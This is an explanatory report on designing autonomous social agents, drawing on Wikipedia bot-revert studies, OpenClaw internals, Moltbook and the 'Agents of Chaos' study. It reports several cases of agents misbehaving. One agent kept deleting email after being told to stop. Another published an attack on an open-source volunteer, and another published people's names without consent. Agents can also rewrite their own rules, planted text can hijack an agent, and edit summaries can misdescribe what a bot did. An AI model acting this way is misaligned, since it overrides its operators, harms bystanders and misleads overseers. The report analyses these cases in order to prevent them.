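# How to design autonomous agents that join online communities without causing conflict or spreading falsehoods

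## What social agents are and how they act on shared platforms

A social agent is software that acts through its own account in an online community and chooses at least some of its actions without a person's approval. Such agents fix links on Wikipedia, submit code to open-source projects, answer questions in chat rooms and, since January 2026, post to one another on a network of their own. Many are run by people who mean well, but even these agents have undone each other's edits for years, flooded volunteers with messages and repeated falsehoods to other agents. People have worked on preventing such problems for more than thirty years, mostly with very simple programs.

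The simplest social agent is a bot, a program that follows fixed rules. For example, a bot might search Wikipedia for a common misspelling and correct it, and anyone who reads its code can tell what it will do with a given page. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2017) uses the word more broadly, for any program that runs continuously, acts without human intervention and reacts to its surroundings. This definition includes web crawlers, which don't need an account on any platform.

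A language-model agent is a social agent whose decisions come from a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) connected to tools and memory. For example, an assistant that someone installed to sort their email might also read a gardening forum and answer questions there. No one wrote those answers in advance, and the person who installed the assistant may never read them. That person is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and can change or stop it. The forum's regulars are a community because they share a platform and expect certain conduct of each other, whether or not the rules are written down.

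Agents differ in how much they decide for themselves. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of live agents by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, places its agents at level 2 on a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). A level 2 agent carries out well-defined sub-tasks, such as sending an email. A level 3 agent also notices when a situation exceeds its competence and hands over to a person, which the agents in the study did not do reliably. That gap is worrying for a community because an agent that can post but cannot tell when to ask first will post without asking.

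### One cycle of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model of the user's choice to chat apps, files, other tools and a scheduler. Peter Steinberger built it in late 2025 and first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot. Its default files are public, so anyone can follow an agent through a whole cycle. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides the cycle into six stages. Something wakes the agent (intake), the program gathers the text the model will see (context assembly), the model picks an action (model inference), a tool carries it out (tool execution), the program sends out the reply as the model produces it (streaming), and the program saves the result (persistence).

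Either a message from the operator or a clock can start the cycle. Earlier in 2026 the main clock was the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes, by default, the program sent the model a fixed prompt to read the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, not repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and answer HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The program then dropped that answer, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, so an uneventful check put no message in anyone's chat. A cron job, named after the Unix scheduler, instead runs at a set time, such as seven each morning for a briefing, and can start without the earlier conversation. Later releases merged the two. In OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the half-hourly check is now an ordinary scheduled job with its own notes, and the program no longer uses HEARTBEAT.md at run time. OpenClaw now calls all such jobs automations.

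Next the program assembles the context. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so OpenClaw has to rebuild the agent's character and history from text files. It pastes these files into the prompt on every turn, as OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes. SOUL.md, the persona file, sets out who the agent is and how it should behave. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions. MEMORY.md holds long-term notes, which the agent distils from its daily logs.

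This arrangement has limits that can affect an agent's conduct. OpenClaw cuts long files, by default at 20,000 characters in the current version, so any rule in the part it cuts never reaches the model. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* also restricts MEMORY.md to the operator's private session because the file may contain personal information. An agent in a group chat therefore works without its long-term notes, including any about the group.

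Suppose the operator has let the agent use Moltbook, the network for agents. The model outputs a command that fetches recent posts, the program runs it and pastes the result into the conversation, and the model continues. Cohney (2026), in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, says this cycle repeats until the task is complete. He also notes that a stranger's text enters the same stream as the operator's instructions, and that the model cannot always tell a legitimate command from a planted one.

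The model uses all this text to pick an action, which may be another search, a comment, a message to the operator or nothing. If it picks a comment, the tool sends it to Moltbook, where it appears under the agent's account. Whether a person sees the comment first depends on the operator. The default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* put emails, tweets and public posts under "Ask first", but OpenClaw's developers describe the safety text in the prompt as advisory. Hard enforcement has to come from outside the prompt, through limits on tools, approval steps or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). Operators can switch these off, and Cohney says many do because approving each command is slow.

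The last step of the cycle is updating the agent's memory. OpenClaw saves the transcript. Under the default instructions, the agent should also write down decisions, lessons and mistakes, because anything it does not save to a file is lost at the next restart. Every few days, it should reread the daily logs, move what is worth keeping into MEMORY.md and remove what is out of date.

The agent can rewrite all of these files, not only its memory. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve", and AGENTS.md includes an instruction to record lessons by editing AGENTS.md itself. Shapira and colleagues confirm that their agents could modify all of the files, including their own operating instructions. An operator who writes a persona file in March therefore cannot assume that the same text governs the agent in June, because the agent may have turned something it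 read in a community into one of its rules. As a safeguard, the template includes a request to tell the user about any change, but the agent can edit that request too.

Memory also fails in simpler ways. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reposted the case of Summer Yue, who had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until she agreed. Her inbox was so large that the program had to compress the conversation. Her instruction was lost in the process, and the agent kept clearing the inbox while she sent it messages to stop. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent told to check email and respond when appropriate answered the same emails repeatedly because nothing in the instruction marked a message as finished. The researchers eventually restricted replies to unread mail. An agent that forgets a prohibition or a past reply in a private inbox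 will do so in a public thread too.

People started most of the agents' actions in the study. The agents rarely scheduled jobs on their own and kept asking for detailed instructions, even one that the researchers had told to act autonomously. This was partly due to a fault in the scheduler, which an upgrade fixed on 10 February. The same laboratory's website, Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, describes agents showing more initiative, such as repairing a broken email connection at three in the morning without being asked. The study deserves more weight because it records how much help the agents needed, whereas the website is partly the agents' own work. However, the study's models date from early 2026, and newer ones may need less prompting.

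### From chat rooms to Moltbook

In 1993, Eggdrop, one of the first known chat bots, began greeting newcomers on Internet Relay Chat, an early system of chat rooms. That same year, *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (Koster, 1993) advised people who wrote web crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. Koster ran a server that crawlers visited regularly, and they annoyed him. One crawler had fetched the same hundred or so documents three times in four days, from a machine that gave no way to identify its operator.

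Crawlers are not social agents because they post nothing, but much of Koster's advice about them would also suit social agents. He first asked whether the robot was needed at all. He advised developers who went ahead to give the robot a name and a contact address, run it slowly, and record where it had been so that it did not loop. If it upset someone, they should keep it away from that person's site and not lecture them on why the cause was worthwhile. These are one administrator's rules of thumb and are not based on measurements.

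Wikipedia was the first large community to make bots a regular part of its workforce. They undo vandalism, check spelling, flag copyright violations and greet new editors, each from its own approved account that is marked as a bot's. Between 2001 and 2010, bots usually made up less than 0.1% of editors in the 13 language editions that Tsvetkova and colleagues examined. By 2014 they were making about 15% of edits across the encyclopedia, and in some small language editions they make more than half.

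Twitter had no such restriction. Bots posted an estimated 24% of all tweets in 2009, according to research that Tsvetkova and colleagues cite. Some sent out alerts or collected news. Others, known as social bots, passed for people, and their operators used them to spread political propaganda.

Scripted bots can send many messages, but someone has to write the templates. Language-model agents don't need templates. In late January 2026, Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic forums called submolts. An operator grants an agent access, and the agent reads and posts by running commands. Human visitors can only read the website. An agent-only community is a platform like this one, where the posting accounts are supposed to be agents.

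Moltbook's size is hard to judge. Shapira and colleagues report 2.6 million registered agents in the first weeks. A few days after the launch, the blogger altsoph, in *Moltbook Anatomy*, compared the site's claim of 1.5 million agents with its 80,473 posts, about one post for every nineteen agents. Most of the registered accounts, if they existed at all, were inactive, and scams and spam soon made up much of the activity from the rest.

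### Harm without intent

Tsvetkova and colleagues classify internet bots by their intended effect, as benevolent bots that support people or malevolent ones that exploit them. The malevolent bots include those on the dating site Ashley Madison, where a 2015 leak revealed that more than 70,000 fake female accounts had sent over 20 million messages. Because these bots did what their operators wanted, advice on considerate design won't change such operators' behavior, and communities have to rely on detecting and removing the accounts.

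The question of design is mainly about well-meant agents that do harm, because their operators would want to prevent the harm if they knew how. The Wikipedia bots that reverted one another were doing useful jobs with the community's approval. In February 2026, an agent that was contributing code to open-source projects published an attack on a volunteer at matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, after he rejected its code. Classifying agents by intention does not help much in such cases, since the operators meant no harm.

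People also pose as agents. Cohney notes that a person could type Moltbook's posting commands by hand, and altsoph took it as obvious that people had written some of the posts. Authorship is even less clear when an operator writes the plan for a new religion into SOUL.md and lets the agent announce it. Cohney thought people were likely behind the most viral posts of the first days, though he was judging by how the posts looked and had no access to logs. Even the possibility is reason to treat evidence from Moltbook with care, because a designer who mistakes a human prank for agent behaviour will try to fix the wrong problem.

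### Where a designer can intervene

Some measures belong in the agent itself, in its persona file, memory, wake schedule, tools and the approvals those tools require. Training by the company that supplies the model also shapes the agent's conduct, but someone building an agent for a community usually takes the model as it comes. Limits on tools are firmer than anything in the persona file because such text is advisory, as OpenClaw's developers point out.

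Platforms can also limit what agents do, and their rules apply even when an operator is careless. Wikipedia requires bots to get approval before editing and usually to wait ten seconds between edits, or five when fighting vandalism. Platforms built for agents have fewer ready-made tools. Bau Lab's agents encountered a serious spam problem on Moltbook, where the usual test for keeping software out doesn't help because legitimate users are also software.

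The operator has duties that no file or platform rule can take over. Koster told robot authors to run a robot only in their presence and to suspend it whenever they would be away for several days, because only they could fix it if it upset people. An OpenClaw agent on the default schedule activates up to 48 times a day, including while its operator is asleep.

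## What counts as a negative interaction: the dispute over Wikipedia's fighting bots

An operator who wants an agent to do no harm needs a way to recognize harm. A negative interaction is an exchange that leaves the community or one of its members worse off, even by accident. A heated argument that ends in a better article doesn't count. Applying this definition requires judgment, because removing a vandal's joke from an article leaves the vandal worse off in some sense, and it is only under the community's own norms that this loss doesn't matter.

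Nobody can judge by hand whether each of millions of exchanges is negative, so researchers look for something a program can count, which on Wikipedia is usually reverts. A revert is an edit that undoes another account's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. Because Wikipedia keeps every version, software can find reverts in any language without understanding the text. In 2017 two teams published counts of how often Wikipedia's bots had reverted each other, but one team interpreted the reverts as fights that went on for years, while the other interpreted them as mostly routine maintenance.

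### Counting reverts between bots

Tsvetkova and colleagues used the edit histories of 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a text, for every version of every article. If two versions have the same hash, the later one restored the earlier one and undid whatever came in between. The team counted the account that restored the old text as the reverter and the account that had first changed that text as the one reverted. They started from 6,627 accounts that looked like bots, confirmed 1,549 of them as bots, merged bots that shared an owner, and left out cases where an account reverted itself.

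On English Wikipedia over the ten years, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia.

These are totals per account, and bots edit far more than people do. Per edit, bots revert each other less often than people do. For English Wikipedia, the supplementary figures from Tsvetkova and colleagues work out at about 2 reverts of another bot per 1,000 bot edits, against 79 reverts of another person per 1,000 human edits. The gap between Portuguese and German bots also shrinks, to 6 per 1,000 against 4. The team warned that the higher totals did not mean bots fought more than humans. But the press release, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), described the 105 reverts as three times the human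 rate. The human figure was 3, so the bot figure was 35 times as high, and neither number is a rate per edit.

The case for calling these reverts fights therefore depends less on their number than on their pattern over time. For each pair of accounts, i and j, the team kept a running score that started at 0, adding 1 whenever i reverted j and subtracting 1 whenever j reverted i. They chose which account to call i so that the score stayed at or above zero most of the time. The score zigzags near zero if the two accounts take turns reverting each other, and climbs if only one of them reverts.

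Two numbers describe the shape of this line. Imbalance is the difference between the two accounts' totals divided by their sum, |r_i − r_j| / (r_i + r_j), where r_i is the number of times i reverted j and r_j the number of times j reverted i. Reciprocity is the share of possible turning points that actually occurred. A turning point is a revert followed by one from the other account, so six reverts allow at most five. Here are three made-up sequences of six reverts:

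| Who reverts, in order | Running score | Imbalance | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| i, j, i, j, i, j | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0/6 = 0 | 5/5 = 1 |
| i, i, i, i, i, i | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6/6 = 1 | 0/5 = 0 |
| i, i, i, j, j, j | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0/6 = 0 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The top row shows a balanced exchange, and the middle row shows an unbalanced one. In the bottom row, the totals are equal, but the accounts changed places only once.

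A third number, latency, measures how slowly the reverts follow each other. It is the average base-10 logarithm of the gaps between them, in seconds. Reverts two minutes apart give a latency of about 2.1, and reverts thirty days apart give about 6.4. Taking logarithms stops one very long gap from dominating the average. For example, gaps of 100 seconds and 1,000,000 seconds have an ordinary average of almost six days, but their latency is 4, which corresponds to under three hours.

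Bots typically reverted each other about a month apart, while reverts between humans clustered around gaps of two minutes, a day and a year. In 46% of bot pairs on English Wikipedia, each bot had reverted the other at least once, compared with 9% of human pairs. Tsvetkova and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort exchanges of more than five reverts into four types. On English Wikipedia, 52% of bot pairs fell into the two more balanced types, compared with 42% of human pairs.

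The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the researchers' two statistical checks suggested that the data did not form clear clusters, and the researchers said they used the types only for comparison. The most evenly balanced type was also more common among humans than among bots in English, French, German and Persian.

A bigger problem is that the running score combines reverts from every article on which two bots met. Suppose bot i makes its three reverts in the bottom row on three articles, and bot j makes its three on three others. The imbalance is 0, as in a tit-for-tat, but the two bots never reverted each other on the same article.

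### Reverts that are cooperation

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examines what the bots were doing when they reverted each other. Both researchers had contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years and had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it. They could therefore read an edit history much as the editors who made it would, but they may also have been inclined to view Wikipedia favorably.

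One common cause was the double redirect. A redirect is a page that only sends the reader to another title, as "Obama" leads to "Barack Obama". Suppose redirect A points to article B, and an editor renames B to C. Wikipedia leaves a redirect at B, so a reader starting at A has to go through B to reach C. Several bots repair such chains by pointing A straight at C. If someone later renames the article back to B, a bot has to point A at B again. Page A then has the same text it had before the first repair, so a program that compares hashes records one bot reverting another.

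Geiger and Halfaker followed one such case on a page about relations between Japan and the United States, where editors disagreed over whether to put spaces around the dash in the title. In February 2009 an editor added the spaces, and a bot called Xqbot repaired a redirect to the page within five hours. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, citing Wikipedia's style guide, and DarknessBot repaired the same redirect. It made 24 similar reverts in the same few minutes because the article had many other redirects. Both bots ran the same code from a shared library, so either could have done the other's work.

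Newspapers had presented Xqbot and DarknessBot as bitter enemies. A news story on Columbia Engineering's website described their exchange as one of the most intense battles, in which Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits and DarknessBot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's. According to the story, the reverts covered 3,629 articles, or about one revert per article. By the trajectory formula, the exchange has an imbalance of only about 0.08, which is close to a perfect tit-for-tat.

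Even more reverts came from interlanguage links, the sidebar links that connect an article to its counterparts in other languages. For years, bots maintained these links in the text of each article, and whenever someone renamed a page, the bots had to update the links to it in all the other editions. In early 2013, many editions began taking the links from Wikidata, a shared database, which made the old ones redundant.

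In a clean-up between 5 and 25 March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had cleared the job with the communities concerned and kept a public page showing where the bot would run. The work finished as planned, with no major objections. The data that Tsvetkova and colleagues used end too early to include Addbot, but their method would count its reverts as conflict.

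Other bots revert each other as part of a division of labour. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it when the lock expires. Bots and people report suspected vandals to administrators on a dedicated page, and other bots clear the reports that an administrator has dealt with. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 bot-bot reverts on that page.

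### How much was real conflict

For their replication, Geiger and Halfaker collected bot-bot reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 on articles. They counted how often the same two bots had reverted each other on the same page. In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot there. Another 4.5% of the reverts belonged to exchanges that ended after one revert in return, and about 1.5% to longer ones. Half of the reverts undid an edit more than 62 days old.

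The share of unanswered reverts is compatible with the earlier finding that 46% of English bot pairs reverted each other, because the two figures cover different periods and count different things. Two bots that both work on thousands of articles will probably each undo the other somewhere, even if almost no single revert gets a reply. Both figures are correct, but only the count per page is close to what people mean by a fight.

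Geiger and Halfaker next sorted the reverts by purpose. Bots on English Wikipedia have to leave a short summary of each edit, and bots elsewhere often do too. The researchers wrote more than 60 text patterns to identify each bot's job from these summaries, then checked random samples against the changes themselves. Double redirects and interlanguage links accounted for 95.8% of the bot-bot reverts to articles. About 3.5% were either known fights, edits whose summaries labelled them as reverts, or edits that the patterns could not classify. The researchers therefore put real conflict at no more than 4%.

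To narrow this down, they kept only reverts made within 180 days of the original edit, by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page. After they also set aside the jobs they considered routine, 3,007 reverts remained, about 0.5% of the total.

How much that lower figure proves depends on whether it was right to remove routine jobs. Before that step, 30,642 reverts, about 5.5% of the total, meet the test of time and repetition, and nearly 27,000 of them are link maintenance. Excluding the double redirects seems right, since the bots were following human renames and often ran identical code. Excluding the interlanguage links is less certain. If language editions had slightly different naming rules, as Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested, some of these reverts could reflect a real disagreement between communities. Geiger and Halfaker blame people who renamed pages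 back and forth, but apart from Addbot they describe the interlanguage work only in general terms.

Of the 1,732 reverts in the final count that the researchers had traced to known fights, 1,722 were on English Wikipedia, the edition they knew best. They may have missed fights in languages they could not read well, so the overall estimate of 0.5% could be too low. For English alone, the same calculation gives about 0.9%. Even if the true figure were several times higher, conflict would still not be the usual reason for one bot to revert another.

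### What survives of the original claim

The two teams disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Tsvetkova and colleagues had already written that disagreements were a small part of what bots did, and that most involved bots specialising in links between languages. They believed the conflict had ended once Wikidata took over those links in 2013. However, they read the reverts as disagreement and concluded that bots on Wikipedia interacted as unpredictably and inefficiently as people. The replication leaves little support for that conclusion. Tsvetkova and colleagues also attributed the conflict to the lack of any formal way for bot owners to coordinate, although a group had reviewed bots on English Wikipedia since 2004.

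Their more modest claim, that useful bots can get stuck undoing each other's work without anyone wanting it, is true. Geiger and Halfaker found clear examples, including a two-and-a-half-year exchange between Mathbot and FrescoBot, and one between AnomieBOT and CyberBot II that reached 41 reverts on a single page in four days. They could not find a fight that Wikipedians had missed or left unsettled. That is reassuring, but researchers can recognise a fight much more easily when people have already discussed it.

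Later work repeats the broad claim but mostly omits the numbers. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-machine social systems* that even simple artificial agents can produce unintended and possibly undesirable outcomes when they are numerous and depend on each other. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) still use the Wikipedia bots in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* to illustrate how software agents may develop persistent conflicts. The bots are a fair example of what can happen, but they are not evidence that such conflicts are common.

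### Conflict between bots and conflict about bots

Even when a revert is part of a real conflict, it does not show what the conflict is about. Geiger and Halfaker distinguish three types of conflict, which they take from Hinds and Bailey's research on teams whose members work in different places. Task conflict is over what needs doing, process conflict is over how to do it, and relationship conflict is over how people treat each other.

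Three kinds of conflict between bots would look the same in a table of reverts. Task conflict occurs if one developer writes a bot to remove Wikipedia images that lack a proper copyright justification and another writes a bot to keep them. Process conflict occurs if both developers want those images removed but their bots reflect a disagreement about what counts as a proper justification. Relationship conflict occurs if one developer gets angry and writes a bot to undo everything the other has done.

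An actual process conflict began in August 2009, when Wikipedians chose a longer name for a category of Super Nintendo games. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles to the new category but forgot to change a page that RussBot followed. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot then moved them again. Geiger and Halfaker report that RussBot's developer soon noticed, corrected the page and wrote to Cydebot's developer to suggest a way to prevent a repeat. The bots had the same goal but took instructions from different places, and their developers had no quarrel.

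A dispute over Mathbot's lists of mathematics articles went much further. The lists included links to redirects and to pages that only list the possible meanings of a title, which English Wikipedia's guidelines discourage. Other bots corrected the links, and Mathbot restored the original ones. Its developer found the lists useful as they were and wanted the other bots to make an exception. The argument lasted two months and ran to 17,500 words. It moved from what the bots should do to how they should do it, and became personal for some of those involved. Eventually, Mathbot followed the guidelines in the public lists and kept separate lists for the mathematics volunteers.

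The Mathbot case was both a conflict between bots, which were programmed to do opposite things, and a conflict about bots, in which people disagreed over what to automate and how. Either can occur without the other. A bug can make bots clash even when their developers agree, and people can argue for weeks over a proposed bot that has never made an edit. Geiger and Halfaker came across many disputes about bots, some of them intense, but left them for later research because their data consisted of reverts.

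The difference affects what a designer should do. A limit on how often an agent may repeat an edit would have reduced the repeated edits by RussBot and Cydebot, but it would not have settled what belonged in the mathematics lists. Not every conflict is a negative interaction, either. Wikipedians encourage each other to make bold changes, revert the ones they dislike and then discuss them, which may improve the article.

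### Harms that leave no revert

Some of the people whom bots may have harmed most are missing from the data. Tsvetkova and colleagues labelled an editor a vandal if other accounts had reverted all their edits, and analysed vandals separately from everyone else. As they acknowledged, this rule also caught newcomers who left discouraged after others undid their first edits. The choice is reasonable for a study of long-running exchanges, since these people did not stay long enough to have any. But someone who gives up on Wikipedia because a bot mistook their first edit for vandalism is worse off. Geiger and Halfaker note that earlier research had raised this problem with anti-vandalism bots.

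Revert counts also leave out wasted attention. The 17,500 words about Mathbot took up many people's time, but that time doesn't appear in a table of reverts. Neither does the time a volunteer has to spend reading an agent's repeated messages, whether or not anyone answers them.

Harassment often happens away from the page people are editing. Editors can be hostile on Wikipedia's discussion pages without reverting anybody. The agent that published an attack on the matplotlib volunteer did not undo any of his work.

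A revert also cannot show whether an agent deceived anyone. Research that Geiger and Halfaker cite found that some newcomers do not know whether they are dealing with a person or a bot, and an edit history does not record what they believed. An agent's description of its work may also be false. Because of a bug, CyberBot II deleted parts of references while describing the edits as rescues in its edit summaries. A language-model agent writes its own descriptions, so an operator has even more reason to check them against what it did.

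Revert counts can be a misleading measure of how much falsehood an agent spreads. Editors may revert an obvious error within minutes but leave a plausible one in the article. An agent that makes convincing mistakes could therefore have fewer reverts than one that makes obvious mistakes, even though more of its errors remain.

### Choosing a metric for an agent

Reverts can still help operators notice a malfunctioning bot. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four busy bots on English Wikipedia over three weeks in January 2019. On 7 January, a bot called RonBot began marking articles about American footballers as having no position listed, although most did list one. Other accounts or the bot itself soon reverted 87% of its edits from that day. A sudden rise in reverts like this is a good reason for an operator to stop the bot and investigate.

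For the other bots, a high revert count was weak evidence of conflict. Cyberbot I mostly reverted itself as it updated tables of statistics. AnomieBOT tidied references and dates. Of its article edits that people reverted, 93% were undone together with an edit by another person, usually because the bot had cleaned up a contribution that a later editor rejected. The sample was small, and the students read only 10 or 20 edits at a time, but they were right that counting reverts was not enough to identify conflict.

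Their conclusion that they had found no bot conflict also depends on what counts as conflict. In one exchange of six edits, people tried to change a page and Cyberbot I overwrote their changes each time, until someone moved the page out of its way. This was not a fight between bots, since only one took part, but it was still a negative interaction because the people could not get the bot to leave their work alone.

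How a metric is defined can determine the result in advance. A total per account makes busy agents look quarrelsome, so an operator should also calculate the rate per action. Operators should count replies within a single page or thread, because pooling them can make unrelated edits look like a feud. A time limit can also exclude relevant edits. Newcomb and Mangane counted only reverts within 24 hours, so they missed RonBot's later repairs of its own mistakes.

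Above all, an operator should read some of the exchanges behind the number. Geiger and Halfaker picked cases from the extremes and the middle of their data, looked up what each bot was supposed to do, and sometimes checked their interpretation with other Wikipedians. Someone testing an agent in a new community could do the same with a few dozen exchanges, including ones that drew no reaction, and ask a regular member which were unwelcome. Tracking complaints, the time people spend on replies and the number of newcomers who return would help show effects that reverts don't measure. To assess accuracy, the operator has to check a random sample of the agent's statements against reliable sources.

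These checks matter even more on forums, where ordinary members usually cannot undo each other's comments, so an agent could annoy other members for months without being reverted.

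## Conflict loops: why agents keep undoing or answering each other, and what stops them

Bots on Wikipedia seldom get stuck undoing each other's work, but when they do, the exchange can go on for years. In such an exchange, called a conflict loop, each agent's edit or message triggers the other's, and neither agent gets closer to its goal. A loop also requires that neither agent remembers the exchange, so each handles the latest edit as if it were the first, and that neither has a stopping rule, such as a limit on how often it will redo the same edit.

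Suppose one bot changes "color" to "colour" wherever the word appears, and another does the opposite. They will keep reversing each other's edits on any page with that word until someone steps in. The loop ends if one bot skips the page, or if one counts its attempts and stops after three. The bot needs a rule for acting on the count, because otherwise it will keep editing no matter how many changes it has logged.

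### Two edit loops on Wikipedia

Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematics topics, which it updated every day. The code for a Wikipedia link can include separate text to display in place of the page's title. Mathbot always filled in this text, even when it was identical to the title, so its link to the article on Xenocrates contained his name twice. Another bot, FrescoBot, tidied link code across the encyclopedia, which included removing such duplicates. Every month or two it shortened Mathbot's links, and Mathbot's next update restored the longer version, although readers saw the same page either way.

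Geiger and Halfaker found that FrescoBot and Mathbot made 41 reverts in this conflict between April 2010 and October 2012. That is about twenty rounds in thirty months, or one every six weeks. Mathbot always responded within a day, so the pace depended on FrescoBot's schedule. The bots' developers had no real disagreement about the links. Nobody noticed the conflict for more than two years, and one of them fixed the problem once someone raised it on a discussion page.

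AnomieBOT and CyberBot II got into a much faster loop in July 2016. AnomieBOT repaired broken references. CyberBot II was supposed to find references with dead links and add a link to a saved copy at the Internet Archive, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT then restored the reference, including the dead link, so CyberBot II tried again. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. Of these reverts, 41 took place in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 35 were on an article about the songwriter Rico Love. Several Wikipedians complained to CyberBot II's developer, who switched the bot off, fixed the bug, restarted it and posted an explanation.

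Wikipedia's usual limit of one edit every ten seconds made no difference to either loop. On the worst page, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II made 41 reverts, about one every two hours and twenty minutes. Even if all 396 reverts had fallen within four days, they would have averaged only one every quarter of an hour. A stricter limit of one revert per bot per page per day would have cut the 41 reverts to about eight, but the bots would have continued on the fifth day. The stricter limit would not have affected Mathbot and FrescoBot.

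A rate limit therefore reduces the damage a loop does each day but doesn't end it. This helps if someone is about to fix the problem, but a slower loop may also be harder to spot. People probably caught the 2016 loop sooner both because it was faster and because deleted references are much more noticeable than duplicated link text.

### Reply loops between language-model agents

Agents that only write messages can get into loops too. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026. Each had an email account, a virtual machine on which it could run any command, and access to a Discord chat server where people and other agents could write to it. Four agents, including two called Ash and Flux, used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model, and the other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers let many people talk to the same agent, which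 goes against OpenClaw's security advice.

Twenty AI researchers then tried to make the agents fail in any way they could think of. Operators can learn from the study how a loop starts, but not how likely one is, because Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that certain failures were possible and did not estimate how often they would happen.

The looping case began when two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down Flux. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried four ways of producing a real loop.

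The researchers first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at growing intervals and stopped after about three minutes. Next they asked it to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash handed the job to two background scripts that would run forever, and reported that the setup was complete. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

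In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare with the copy's. Ash identified the mistake but did nothing about it, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. An agent that can't recognise its own messages may be able to loop without another agent.

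Only the fourth attempt produced a long exchange. The researchers told Ash and Flux to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question, so each reply would trigger another. The two agents started with a question about how agents should coordinate, then wrote a coordination protocol and saved it as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

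The two published versions of the study give different accounts of how long this lasted. In the February version, Shapira and colleagues reported that it ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and that the owner eventually intervened. In the revised version on their website, they report that it lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that ran the relay. The shorter figure is probably right, because the revised version links to the chat logs from that day. The revised account is also less alarming, because the agents stopped even though nobody had given them a stopping rule.

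Both agents could read the conversation, so a lack of memory does not explain why it continued for an hour. Whether this was a conflict loop is also debatable, because the protocol was a kind of progress, even though nobody had asked for one.

The agent that kept answering the same emails was also looping without a partner, because each old message kept triggering a reply. The researchers first told it to find its own way of keeping track, then restricted it to unread mail. The restriction works because handling a message also marks it as read, so it no longer triggers a reply.

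An agent that says it will stop replying may not stop. In another case, a researcher confronted Ash for publishing the names of six people without their consent. Ash wrote more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to mute a channel or filter incoming messages. A reliable stopping rule therefore has to be part of the program that delivers messages to the model. Research that Shapira and colleagues cite found circular exchanges in seven systems besides OpenClaw that run several agents together.

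### The reproduction number

In a group, an exchange tends to grow if each message sets off more than one further message on average, and dies out if it sets off fewer than one. This average is the exchange's reproduction number, similar to the number epidemiologists use to describe how many people each patient infects on average in an outbreak.

Suppose five agents share a chat room and each answers any message from another agent with probability 0.3. Every message has four possible repliers, so it draws 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 replies on average, which is the reproduction number. Starting from one message, the average number of replies rises to 1.44 in the second round and about 6 in the tenth. There is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that nobody answers the first message, and about 60% of exchanges die out by chance at some point. In this model, the other 40% never end.

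If n agents each answer every message from another agent with probability p, a message draws an average of R = (n − 1)p replies, where R is the reproduction number. If R is below 1, a first message leads to an average total of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) messages, including itself. For example, with five agents and p = 0.15, R is 0.6 and the average total is 2.5 messages.

Group size matters as much as the agents' readiness to reply. If each agent answers 15% of the others' messages, a group of five is safe because the reproduction number is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. In a group of 50, it is 49 × 0.15 = 7.35, and each agent would have to answer fewer than one message in 49 to keep it below 1. An operator who tests an agent in a small room therefore can't assume it will behave well in a large one.

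Two agents that always answer each other, as Ash and Flux had to, have a reproduction number of exactly 1, so their exchange neither grows nor dies out. If each ignored one message in ten at random, the number would fall to 0.9 and the average exchange would last ten messages. Delaying replies would not change the number, because they would still arrive, so a rate limit lowers the number only if it discards messages.

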